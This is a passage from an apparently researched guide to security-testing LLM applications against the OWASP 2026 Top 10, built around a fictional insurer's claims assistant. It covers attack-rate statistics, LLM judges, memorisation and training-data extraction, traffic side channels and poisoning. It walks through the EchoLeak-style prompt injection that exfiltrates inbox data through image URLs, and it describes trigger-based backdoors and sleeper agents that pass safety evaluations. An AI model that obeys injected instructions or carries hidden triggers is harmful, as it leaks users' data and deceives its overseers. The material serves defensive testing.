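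*Application internals* include the system prompt, program code, tool permissions, logs and index of stored passages. Testers who have these can compare a supposedly leaked prompt with the real one. They can also bypass the model and call the claims lookup directly, as the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends. A direct call gives a much clearer result, because the code either returns the stranger's record or rejects the request, and normally does the same thing every time.

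With the *model weights*, testers can run the model on their own machines as often as they like, without the filters around it. They can also measure what the answers don't show, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token. This is mainly useful for finding poisoning and memorised training data. The insurer rents its base model, so its testers will probably get the adapter at most.

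The *build and data pipeline* is everything that produces the application, including the old claim letters used for fine-tuning, the outside packages, and the systems and people that can change either. Tests for Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning depend heavily on it, because a tampered letter may leave no visible trace in an adapter trained on it.

These levels can't be ranked in a single order, because a researcher who downloads an open model has its weights but knows nothing about the insurer's lookup, while the insurer knows the lookup fully but may never see the weights. Within a single application, though, it makes sense to start from the outside. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, takes this approach to testing before launch, covering an application's outputs first and then its components.

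### OWASP's two testing guides

OWASP released version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025. The guide's repository contains 32 test cases in four layers: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. The application layer covers prompts, interfaces and tools, and the model layer covers how the model responds to hostile or unusual input. The infrastructure layer includes servers, packages and plugins, and the data layer includes material used for training and retrieval. Kumar writes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025* that these layers match those in Google's Secure AI Framework.

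Each test case has the same form, which Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* gives as an objective, an execution, an interpretation of the response and a recommended remedy. The guide doesn't prescribe particular tools. A test case for the claims lookup could look like this:

1. Objective: find out whether a logged-in customer can obtain another customer's claim.
2. Execution: create two accounts with invented claims. From one account, request the other's claim through the chat, through an uploaded document and by calling the lookup directly.
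3. Interpretation: the test fails if the lookup returns the other customer's record by any of these routes, whatever the assistant then displays.
4. Remedy: check the claim number against the logged-in account in code, then repeat the test.

Srivastava advises testers to record the input, the model's response, the tool call and the resulting action so that others can reproduce the finding. This matters more than for ordinary software because a developer who tries the same input once may see nothing wrong.

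Frank Balonis of the software company Kiteworks told ReversingLabs that the 32 cases "give teams something concrete to work with", but they don't match the Top 10 one to one. Judging by their titles, three tests relate to Excessive Agency (limits on agentic behaviour, plugin boundaries and misuse of capabilities) and two relate to Misinformation. Tests for biased content and explainability have no counterpart on the list, because the guide covers fairness and transparency as well as security. The guide also came out nine months before the 2026 edition. A company that ran all 32 tests would have to re-sort the results to report them by Top 10 category.

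OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) focuses more on organising a whole exercise. It divides the work into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. For the insurer, testers would attack the model alone, then the prompts and filters around it, then the servers, and finally watch what the assistant does in use. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* reports that the guide also considers risks from three perspectives: security for the operator, and safety and trust for the users. The assistant can harm users without a security breach. For example, if it wrongly tells a customer that water damage isn't covered, the customer may never make the claim.

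OWASP has since added a GenAI Red Teaming Manual with an eight-phase method. According to the vendor NeuralTrust, the first phase is planning and scoping, when a team defines its objectives and assembles people with the right mix of skills.

### Tests for six of the categories

The table gives a basic test for six of the ten categories. The other four (disclosure, poisoning, supply chain and consumption) need more specialised methods, such as planting marked data or tracing a component to its source.

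| 2026 category | What the test checks | Access needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Whether instructions in a message, document, image or tool result change what the assistant does | Conversation for messages and uploads; application internals for other inputs and for the logs | The assistant acts on the planted instruction, even if a later control prevents harm |
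| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Whether tools can do more than the task requires | Application internals, including permissions | A tool has a function the task doesn't need, or completes a request that the user has no right to make |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Whether answers are right and supported, including when the documents contain no answer | Conversation, plus a set of checked answers | Wrong or unsupported answers exceed a limit set before the test |
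| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Whether a user can extract or reconstruct the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text | Conversation to try it; application internals to confirm it | The output reveals hidden rules, names or parameters that match the real ones |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Whether the search respects permissions, whether a planted document distorts its results, and whether stored vectors reveal their source text | Application internals, with accounts for at least two users | The search returns a forbidden passage or favours the planted one, or a tester recovers private text from the vectors |
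| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | What other components do with model output that contains markup, code or database syntax | Conversation for what the user sees; application internals for everything else | A component runs the output, or renders it as active content, when it should treat it as plain text |

For Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, the OWASP AI Exchange counts a test as failed if the search returns another customer's passage, even if the model leaves it out of the answer. Its reason is that the data has already crossed the boundary that was supposed to contain it. The passage is now in the context window, and only the model's behaviour keeps the customer from seeing it.

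To test for Improper Output Handling, the testing company AppSec Labs checks each place where an answer can appear, such as the chat bubble, a summary panel, a notification and an exported document. Different programmers may have written the code for each place, so finding that the chat bubble is safe is only weak evidence that the exported document is safe too.

Even a leaked tool description counts as a failure under Hidden Context Exposure. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tools and the limits of its safeguards before they attack.

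Tests for Prompt Injection need to measure both whether an attack misled the model and whether it caused harm. Bright Security, another vendor, notes that a prompt may alter a model's plan but do no harm because an authorisation check blocks the tool call, and that a harmless-looking reply can conceal an unsafe request running in the background. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, the assistant requests a stranger's claim in 40 of them, and the lookup code refuses all 40. The attack success rate is 4% for misleading the model and 0% for obtaining the claim. Reporting both rates avoids the unnecessary alarm that the 4% alone would cause and shows how much depends on a single check.

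Misinformation can occur without an attacker, so the relevant figure is the error rate on ordinary questions. That rate depends heavily on which questions are chosen. An assistant could answer 99% of routine questions correctly and still get half of the questions about flood damage wrong.

### Why one run proves little

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A different choice early in an answer can lead to a different answer, so the same attack may fail once and work the next time, even if nothing has changed. Tests for conventional software mostly assume that the same input gives the same output. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026), from the security firm NVISO, describes teams that still wonder what they have validated after all their tests pass.

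The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that neither one refusal nor one failure is enough to establish how resilient a system is. A single refusal proves almost nothing, but a single failure does prove that the attack can work. If the harm is a leaked medical report, that is reason enough to fix the vulnerability.

Testers repeat each attack and report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The overall rate doesn't show whether some attack texts work much more often than others. Suppose a tester runs 50 different attack texts 20 times each and gets ten successes in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 1%. Those successes could come from ten texts that each worked once in 20 tries, or from a single text that worked half the time. An attacker who has that single text will probably need only a couple of tries. A useful report therefore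 gives the rate for each text as well as the overall rate.

Low rates are less reassuring than they look, because attackers can repeat themselves too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack that works 1% of the time (*p* = 0.01) has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries (*k* = 100). At three cents per question, those tries would cost the insurer $3.

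If the testers never succeed, the true success rate could still be above zero, but the same formula gives an upper bound. If the rate were *p*, all *n* attempts would fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large (3 is roughly the negative natural logarithm of 0.05). At any higher rate, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be more than 95%.

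If an attack fails in all of 300 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. With 20 failed attempts the bound is about 14%, slightly below the approximation's 15%. With one failed attempt the exact bound is 95%, so a single refusal is compatible with an attack that works 90% of the time.

Together, the two formulas determine how large a test has to be. After 300 clean attempts, the insurer can't rule out an attack success rate of 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of getting in. To bring that chance below 5%, the rate has to be under about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,840 clean attempts to support. Running the model for that many attempts would cost only about $175, but reading the results at a minute each would take a person 97 hours.

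### Attackers who adapt

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that works through a list at random, but less so for an attacker who reads the refusal, changes something and tries again.

Suppose each of an attacker's first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker then knows enough about the filter to raise the chance to 5%. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 95%, compared with 63% if the chance stays at 1%. The simple formula can also overestimate the probability. If one of 100 texts always works and the other 99 never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because repetition adds nothing. An attacker who instead tries a new text after each failure is certain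 to succeed by the hundredth attempt.

The 3/*n* bound covers only attempts like the ones in the test. If the insurer makes 3,000 attempts with texts from a public collection and none succeeds, the bound of 0.1% applies only to that collection. If the company that sold the filter had used the same collection to build it, a result of zero would be expected. An attacker could buy the same filter, practise against it in private, and then attack with a text that works.

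The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a safeguard that holds on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth, so testing with single messages, even a thousand of them, is a poor guide to how a system behaves in a long chat.

The best response is to let the testers adapt as well. They should know how the filters work and have time to change their approach after each failure. A result such as "two experienced testers who knew the filter design failed to obtain another customer's claim in five days" doesn't translate into a probability, but it describes something much closer to an attack. Adaptation also helps far less against controls outside the model. An attacker can reword a request forever, and the lookup code will still compare the claim number with the logged-in account. (The code may have other flaws, which is why the application still needs a conventional penetration test.)

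### When a program marks the results

Few companies will pay someone to read 5,840 conversations, so testers use an automated judge. This is simple for some goals, such as obtaining a stranger's claim, where a program can check the database log for what the lookup returned. It is harder to decide whether an answer about water damage is misleading, and testers often give the transcript to a second language model with instructions on how to mark it.

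A test result depends as much on which evidence is scored as on the quality of the judge. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a test plan for PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft tool that sends test prompts to a model and scores the responses. PyRIT doesn't natively observe the tool calls an application makes. It could therefore count a response as a successful attack if it falsely reports opening a stranger's file, or as a refusal if the model opened the file but the response doesn't mention it.

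The same plan sensibly counts ambiguous responses separately. If 900 of 1,000 responses are refusals, 20 are clear successes and 80 are ambiguous, the attack success rate could be from 2% to 10%. That range is lost if the judge has to answer yes or no.

A judge can miss real successes or raise false alarms, and when successes are rare, false alarms distort the reported success rate more. For example, if a judge misses 20% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures (both assumed rates), and 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, it flags 80 of the successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. The reported rate is then 2.8% when the true rate is 1%, and about seven in ten flagged conversations are false alarms.

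A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

In this example, that is (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 1%. But the result depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the tester assumed 2.5% instead of 2%, it would be about 0.4%. It is usually better to have a person read every conversation the judge flagged, which here means 278 instead of 10,000.

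That deals with the false alarms but not the misses. Of the 9,722 conversations the judge didn't flag, only 20 are real successes, so a random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one on average. To measure misses, testers have to give the judge realistic conversations in which they already know the attack succeeded. Misses also weaken a result with no flags. If the judge misses a fifth of successes, no flags in *n* attempts gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 3.75/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

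A judge's error rates on one application may not carry over to another, because a judge that recognises a leaked password may be bad at spotting a misleading answer about insurance. People are also an imperfect standard, since the two researchers who read the GitHub advisories didn't always agree. If the judge is a language model, it reads text the attacker wrote, so an instruction in that text, aimed at the assistant or the judge, can affect the verdict.

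### Why an untested category hasn't passed

Suppose the insurer hires testers for two days with conversation-only access. They test for Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Hidden Context Exposure and Misinformation, and find a problem in one of these categories. The summary page lists all ten categories and marks that one red and the other nine green, including the six that nobody tested.

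With one failed attack, the upper bound on the success rate is 95%. With no attempts, it is 100%, which rules out nothing. Errors in the green marks are also likely to be systematic, because testers tend to skip the categories that need more access, such as Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning. If a corporate buyer treats the Top 10 as a baseline, the insurer has a commercial reason to leave the marks as they are.

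The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report untested threat categories explicitly and to treat gaps in coverage as findings. This means recording "not tested" as a result, with the reason. Even for categories that were tested, a description of the test is better than the word "passed". For example, "No success in 300 attempts, through the chat only, against the version of 3 September" shows the basis for the result and that nobody tried uploaded documents.

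A test result should include the version of the assistant tested, because the assistant can change without the insurer doing anything, for example when the hosting company updates the model. Srivastava recommends retesting after any change to the model or its instructions, and at regular intervals, such as every quarter, even if nothing has changed. A result from before an update applies to a different system, so any category that hasn't been retested since the update should be marked "not tested" again.

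An assistant that doesn't use embeddings can't have weaknesses in them, so "not applicable" is an accurate entry for that category if someone has checked the design. If the insurer later adds document search that uses embeddings, the entry becomes "not tested" on the day the search goes live.

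## Sensitive information disclosure

LLM02:2026 covers any application built on a language model that exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data "through an unauthorized channel", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The word "channel" makes the category broader than its predecessor, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, which dealt mainly with model output. HackerDNA, a company that trains security testers, lists several more channels for 2026: the arguments a model passes to its tools, reasoning traces (the working some models write before answering), retrieved passages, logs, embeddings, and patterns in timing or token length. Copying the model itself through queries falls under Unbounded Consumption.

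Suppose the insurer gives its claims assistant a second tool, an outside weather service that confirms whether there was a storm on a given day. The service needs only a date and a postcode. If the model also sends the customer's name and injury, the insurer has disclosed them, even though the answer on the customer's screen is fine.

Users can also disclose sensitive data in their prompts. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* describes how Samsung employees gave away confidential semiconductor source files when they used ChatGPT to debug code.

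Whether a channel is authorised depends on who receives the information. A medical report may go to the claimant and the claims handler, but not to the weather service, and probably not to the engineers who read the logs. A tester needs a list of who may receive what before the test starts, because without one people can dispute whether a finding is a disclosure.

Sensitive information can leak from the model's weights, the context window or network traffic, and a fix for one usually does not protect the other two.

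### Text memorised in training

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it has seen. For an ordinary sentence, most of the increase comes from patterns that the sentence shares with thousands of others. A policy number follows no such pattern, so the model can only get better at predicting it by storing it. If someone later types the words that came before the number, the model may output the number.

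Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, showed this with a single sentence. They added "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text. When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-" and took the most likely next character each time, it completed the number. They had taken care not to train the model for too long, which is a commonly suspected cause of memorization.

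A made-up string that testers plant in data to see whether it later leaks is called a *canary*. To measure how strongly a model has memorised one, the researchers defined its *exposure*. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills it with a random number and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the tester ranks every number that could have filled the gap by how probable the model makes it. Then

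exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the canary).

Nine digits give a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary that ranks first therefore has an exposure of 29.9, the maximum, and one that ranks thousandth has 19.9. A canary the model had learned nothing about would typically land in the middle of the ranking, with an exposure of 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the ranking. In the researchers' experiment, the canary ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked candidate, which differed from it by one digit.

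A string with high exposure may still not appear in a chat. In the same experiment, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, while the canary began with 2, so a casual user wouldn't have seen it. An attacker who knew the first few digits or used a better search method could have found it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants canaries in fine-tuning data, therefore checks what the model generates and also compares the probability of the true code with that of other codes. This comparison can detect slight memorisation even when the generated text shows none.

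Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computing, so testers can compare the canary with a random sample instead. If none of 1,000 random candidates ranks above it, then by the 3/*n* bound from repeated trials, fewer than about 0.3% of all candidates do, so its exposure is at least 8.4. The true figure could still be as high as 29.9. Carlini and colleagues get a closer estimate by fitting a curve to the sample's scores and extrapolating.

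They also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into training data of about a billion sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest ones. Even at 10,000 repetitions, exposure reached only about 10, which ranks the canary in the top thousandth of candidates but is far too low for their methods to extract it.

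The insurer's adapter is probably more like the small model than like Smart Compose. It is trained on a few thousand letters and may process each one several times, so one customer's details make up a much larger share of its training than they would for Smart Compose.

### From canaries to whole books

Canaries measure the risk for invented secrets, but researchers have also tried to extract real training text from finished models. In 2021, a team led by Carlini extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some of them containing names and phone numbers. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same to ChatGPT. According to Promptfoo's *Sensitive Information Disclosure in LLMs*, they told the model to repeat the word "poem" indefinitely, and it eventually produced training data that included email addresses and phone numbers. HackerDNA, citing OWASP, reports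 that they extracted more than 10,000 unique examples for about $200. OpenAI had trained this model to behave as a polite assistant, which evidently hid the memorised text without removing it.

More recent studies have used books, because researchers can check the output against the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, measuring the probability that a model would continue a passage with exactly the right 50 tokens. Memorisation varied greatly between books and generally increased with model size. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books, and a few entirely.

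Anyone can download those models and read off the probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models instead. The researchers extracted *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. More often, the output followed a book for part of the first chapter and then diverged. They tried only fourteen books, usually with one run each, and they don't claim that any of the four models is safer than another.

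Tests that look only for exact matches miss some memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts continuations that are up to five small edits away from the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the model had no measurable chance of producing the exact text but an 86% chance of producing a version within five edits of it.

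Famous books are a poor proxy for a claim letter, though, because a model's web training data may contain the same page of Harry Potter hundreds of times but a letter only once or a few times. The book studies show that large models can store long texts and that a chat interface doesn't reliably prevent the models from reproducing them. Canaries are better evidence for a secret that appears once. Such secrets do get into training data. SC Media reports more than 12,000 live keys and other credentials in datasets that include Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

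### Data in the wrong context window

A model can leak data it hasn't memorized. If the application puts someone else's record in the context window, the mistake happened before the model ran. The model has no list of who may read what. Even so, developers often assume that a model will protect private data by itself, according to Steve Wilson, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*.

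Most real leaks are fairly mundane, according to HackerDNA. A company connects its document search to a shared drive with careless permissions, and the search works as designed but returns files that should have been restricted.

Other leaks need an attacker. Cyron Intel's *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained* describes a crafted email that caused a mainstream copilot to send out data from a user's inbox when the user simply asked for a summary. The description fits EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. A leak of this kind takes four steps:

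1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions for the assistant. The mail system delivers it, as it delivers other mail from strangers.
2. The victim asks for a summary. The application puts the attacker's email in the same context window as the victim's private messages.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes private data into its answer, for example inside the web address of an image.
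4. The program that displays the answer loads the image automatically and thereby sends the address, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The victim never clicks on anything. Prompt Injection covers the second and third steps, and Improper Output Handling covers the fourth. The result is sensitive information disclosure.

HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition recommends checking whether a system combines what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. An email assistant needs access to private mail and can't easily exclude mail from strangers, so the practical choice is to stop it from sending information out, starting by blocking automatic image loading.

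### What network traffic gives away

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. With the encryption most websites use, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. Assistants send their answers in pieces, often one token at a time, so users can start reading early. Someone watching the connection can therefore see the sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them, which depend on the words in the answer.

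In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied how much an observer, such as an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the café Wi-Fi, could learn from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages exchanged with a language model. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the conversations about money laundering from message sizes and timing alone, then tested them with 20 phrasings that weren't used in training.

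They scored the attack by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect attack scores 100%, and random guessing on this data scores about 50%. The best attack on each model scored between 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and practically 100%, for Mistral Large. The study's text puts 17 of the 28 models above 98%, but its own results show 12 above that line and one exactly on it. (Seventeen is the right count for 97%.)

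Very few people in real traffic ask about money laundering, so false alarms matter much more. For one target conversation among 10,000 others, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision for 17 models, even when the attack catches a fifth of the targets. This projection rests on a small test, since their numbers fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. With a set of that size, a single false alarm would reduce precision to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is the figure they report for four of the models.

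"100% precision" seems to mean no false alarms in roughly 2,340 tries. By the 3/*n* rule, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13 in 10,000. An attack that catches one target in five would then raise some 64 false alarms for each correct one. That is the pessimistic end of the range, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. But an observer who watches the same person for weeks can combine many weak signals, and the attack improved as the classifiers received more data.

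The researchers tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. Adding random-length padding to each piece of the answer reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Mixing in fake messages reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubles or triples the traffic. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better on most of the other models they tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding.

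For the insurer, the equivalent leak would let an observer tell that a customer was asking about an injury rather than a windscreen.

### Testing for disclosure

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries in fine-tuning data | Text that the adapter has memorised | Text that the base model memorised before the insurer rented it |
| Canaries in records and documents | A planted string in any channel the tester can search | Paraphrases, translations and channels nobody searched |
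| The same questions from accounts with different permissions | Records or passages that reach the wrong user | Permissions that are themselves wrong |
| Log inspection | Data in tool arguments, reasoning traces and retrieved passages | Anything the application doesn't log, and the hosting company's own logs |
| Timing and size measurement | Differences that reveal a topic or the existence of a document | Signals that need more data or a better classifier |

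To use canaries in training data, the tester has to plant them before training and needs the model's token probabilities afterwards. Canaries in records are easier to use. The insurer could create a fictional customer with a fictional illness, "Quillfern syndrome", and search every answer, log file and outgoing request for the illness's name. The search should allow for small differences, given what the *Gatsby* passage showed about exact matches. It would still miss an answer that described the illness without naming it.

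Testing with two accounts is the most direct way to find leaks between customers, as long as the testers repeat the questions. HackerDNA advises comparing the text, the number of results, the search scores and the response times. This method can miss overly broad permissions on a shared drive. If every employee has access to the salary file, an employee who obtains it through the assistant passes the permission check.

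Logs record the steps behind an answer, so testers can look there for the customer's injury in a request to the weather service. SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* also recommends monitoring logs for odd prompts and unusually detailed responses. But a log that records whole context windows holds a second copy of everybody's claims, often with looser permissions than the first, so testers should check who can read it.

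Timing tests need many repetitions. Suppose a search takes 20 milliseconds longer when a forbidden document exists, and response times otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. A tester would need about 400 requests with the document present and 400 with it absent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

### What the controls cost

With an *access check before retrieval*, the application first works out which passages this customer may see and then searches only those. HackerDNA notes that applications frequently search the whole index and filter afterwards, so result counts and response times can reveal that other people's documents exist. Filtering afterwards can also make the answers worse, because if three of the five closest passages belong to someone else, the model gets only two. The main drawback of checking first is upkeep,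 since the permissions on every stored passage must be updated with each change in the original document. This control does not address memorised text or network traffic.

*Data minimisation* means giving the model only the data it needs for a task. The claim record takes up 450 tokens, but a customer who asks about a claim's progress needs only a status and a date, perhaps 30 tokens. Sending only those fields saves the insurer a little money on every question and leaves less data that could leak, but some follow-up questions will need another lookup, and somebody has to decide which fields each question requires. The insurer can also minimise the data it uses for fine-tuning. The old letters are there to teach style, and they will do that almost as well if the names, numbers and diagnoses are replaced with invented ones. Software that does this automatically will miss some details, because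 a phrase like "the mayor's broken hip" identifies a person without naming them.

*Output filters* are easy to add because the rest of the application stays as it is. A simple one could block any answer containing a claim number that isn't the customer's. But it checks only the channel it is placed on, so it won't stop the request to the weather service. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of 10,000 daily answers also turns away 100 customers a day. Filters work poorly with streaming, because they can't remove words already on the screen. An instruction in the system prompt not to reveal certain data is even easier to add, but OWASP warns that the model may not follow it.

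*Differential privacy* limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. The training software caps each record's influence and adds random noise. A number called ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance in most practical versions. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, which guarantees very little. The guarantee is also weaker for people who appear in many records. If ε is 0.1 per letter and the training data includes 40 letters from one customer, the factor for that customer can reach e⁴, or about 55.

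In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, this was the only method that eliminated memorisation completely. Stopping the training early didn't, and neither did dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. The method did reduce quality somewhat, and the noise would probably reduce it more for the insurer than for Google, because the insurer has only a few thousand letters to average over. Invented names look like the better choice for this adapter, but they aren't an option for a company that has to train on the real details, as Google did with Smart Compose.

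### Three hard cases

Suppose a programmer puts the password for the claims database in the system prompt. Invicti reports that credentials in the context window count as sensitive information disclosure in their own right, in addition to any Hidden Context Exposure. Read literally, this means that the disclosure has happened before any customer extracts the password. That is reasonable, because the password has gone to the hosting company with every request and perhaps into several logs, and the model never needed it, since ordinary program code runs the query. A tester who finds the password should report it without first having to extract it from the assistant, and the insurer should remove the password and change it.

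SC Media, writing about the 2025 edition, advised readers to guard the system prompt like a key. The 2026 text, as Invicti quotes it, says that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". This is safer advice for anyone who might otherwise put a password there.

A correct guess is harder to classify. If someone asks the assistant for a neighbour's month of birth and it correctly answers "March", that is very weak evidence of a leak, because a model with no information about the neighbour would be right about one time in twelve. If the assistant got 60 out of 100 policyholders right, when chance would give about eight, it would almost certainly be drawing on their data. The test should be whether the answer depends on confidential information about the person. The exposure measure uses the same logic when it compares the true string with strings that were never in the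 data. A lucky guess therefore isn't disclosure, even if it embarrasses the neighbour just as much. An observer's guess from packet sizes does count, because the sizes depend on what the customer and the assistant wrote.

The last case is a chatbot system whose database someone leaves open to the internet. The definition seems to cover this, since the system contains a language model and the internet is an unauthorised channel. But the model plays no part in the leak, and the older OWASP list for web applications had an entry for this sort of failure, Sensitive Data Exposure.

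There is a better case for counting a leak in this category if the data would not have leaked without the model. An open database of insurance claims would have leaked anyway, but a store of chat transcripts exists only because customers talked to the assistant. If OWASP's classifiers filed many open databases under this category, its second place is partly due to ordinary configuration mistakes, which no filter on a chatbot's answers would have prevented.

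## Data and model poisoning

A database left open to the internet lets strangers read the insurer's documents. If they can also write to it, they can change the answers customers get. This is *poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of what a model learns or retrieves, which LLM05:2026 covers. The previous version, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, covered data for pre-training, fine-tuning and embeddings. According to Respan, the 2026 entry extends to any point where an application ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and to the distribution of finished models.

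Poisoning needs an attacker, and *3. Development-time threats*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, places accidental false data outside the scope of security. If a clerk uploads last year's policy wording by mistake, that is not poisoning, even though the assistant gives the same wrong answers as if a fraudster had uploaded it. The 2025 entry was looser and listed unverified training data among its examples. Testers can rarely tell from a false passage why it is false, so they should look up who added it and when.

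OWASP's *2. Input threats* describes attacks through crafted input to a deployed system, which include prompt injection. In practice, prompt injection differs from poisoning in how far the damage spreads. An instruction in an uploaded invoice affects the conversation it was uploaded to, while a false passage in the policy index affects every customer whose question retrieves it, until someone removes it. Prompt injection can also lead to poisoning, if an injected instruction makes the application save text to its own index.

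OWASP uses the word *sabotage* for poisoning that spoils a model's response to ordinary input. Poisoning can also create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. OWASP's example is a weapon's camera system. If an attacker labels pictures of houses as fighter planes, a good test set may expose the problem, but it probably won't if the attacker mislabels only houses with white crosses on the door, because the test set is unlikely to include such houses.

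### Where the corruption gets in

During pre-training, the first and longest round of training, developers train a model on text copied mostly from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. The attacker would edit articles just before Wikipedia publishes a snapshot, so that volunteers revert the edits too late. Some datasets, such as the image collection LAION-400M, hold only web addresses, so whoever controls an address can change what people later download from it.

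Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people, often outside contractors. The insurer fine-tunes on old claim letters, some of which quote customers. A customer who put the same odd sentence into 20 complaints may have gotten it into the training data without access to the insurer's computers.

At the embedding stage, an attacker who can alter the stored vectors can make the search return a passage for unrelated questions. The insurer's text is unchanged, so reading the documents won't reveal the attack.

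An attacker can corrupt retrieval without training the model, for example by adding a forged policy passage to the document store, which can influence the next answer. OWASP argues that a document store controls a model's behaviour much as training data does, and so needs the same protection.

Finally, someone can edit the weights or swap the file that contains them. The data then stays clean, and inspecting it shows nothing. The insurer is exposed through its adapter and its rented base model. (A poisoned model from a public repository is also a Supply Chain problem.)

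### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose 40 of the insurer's letters mention a firm called Harrow & Finch Roofing, and each one states that the insurer pays for the repair in full. Fine-tuning on each letter makes the assistant more likely to produce that statement after the firm's name. The other letters never mention the firm, so they do little to counteract this. The assistant then promises full payment to the firm's customers and treats everyone else normally.

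A careful attacker adds contrasting examples to the training data so that only the trigger activates the backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToxScreen*, where they built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. To make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they trained it on requests containing the trigger, paired with compliant answers, and on the same requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.

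*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors in models with one and eight billion parameters, where a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger, while others carried the signal through the layers or tracked the output language. The features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so finding them may not be enough to disable the backdoor.

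*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style rather than a strange word, and others that need several words in different parts of the prompt. A "sleeper agent" can be triggered by harmless context, such as the current year in the system prompt, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

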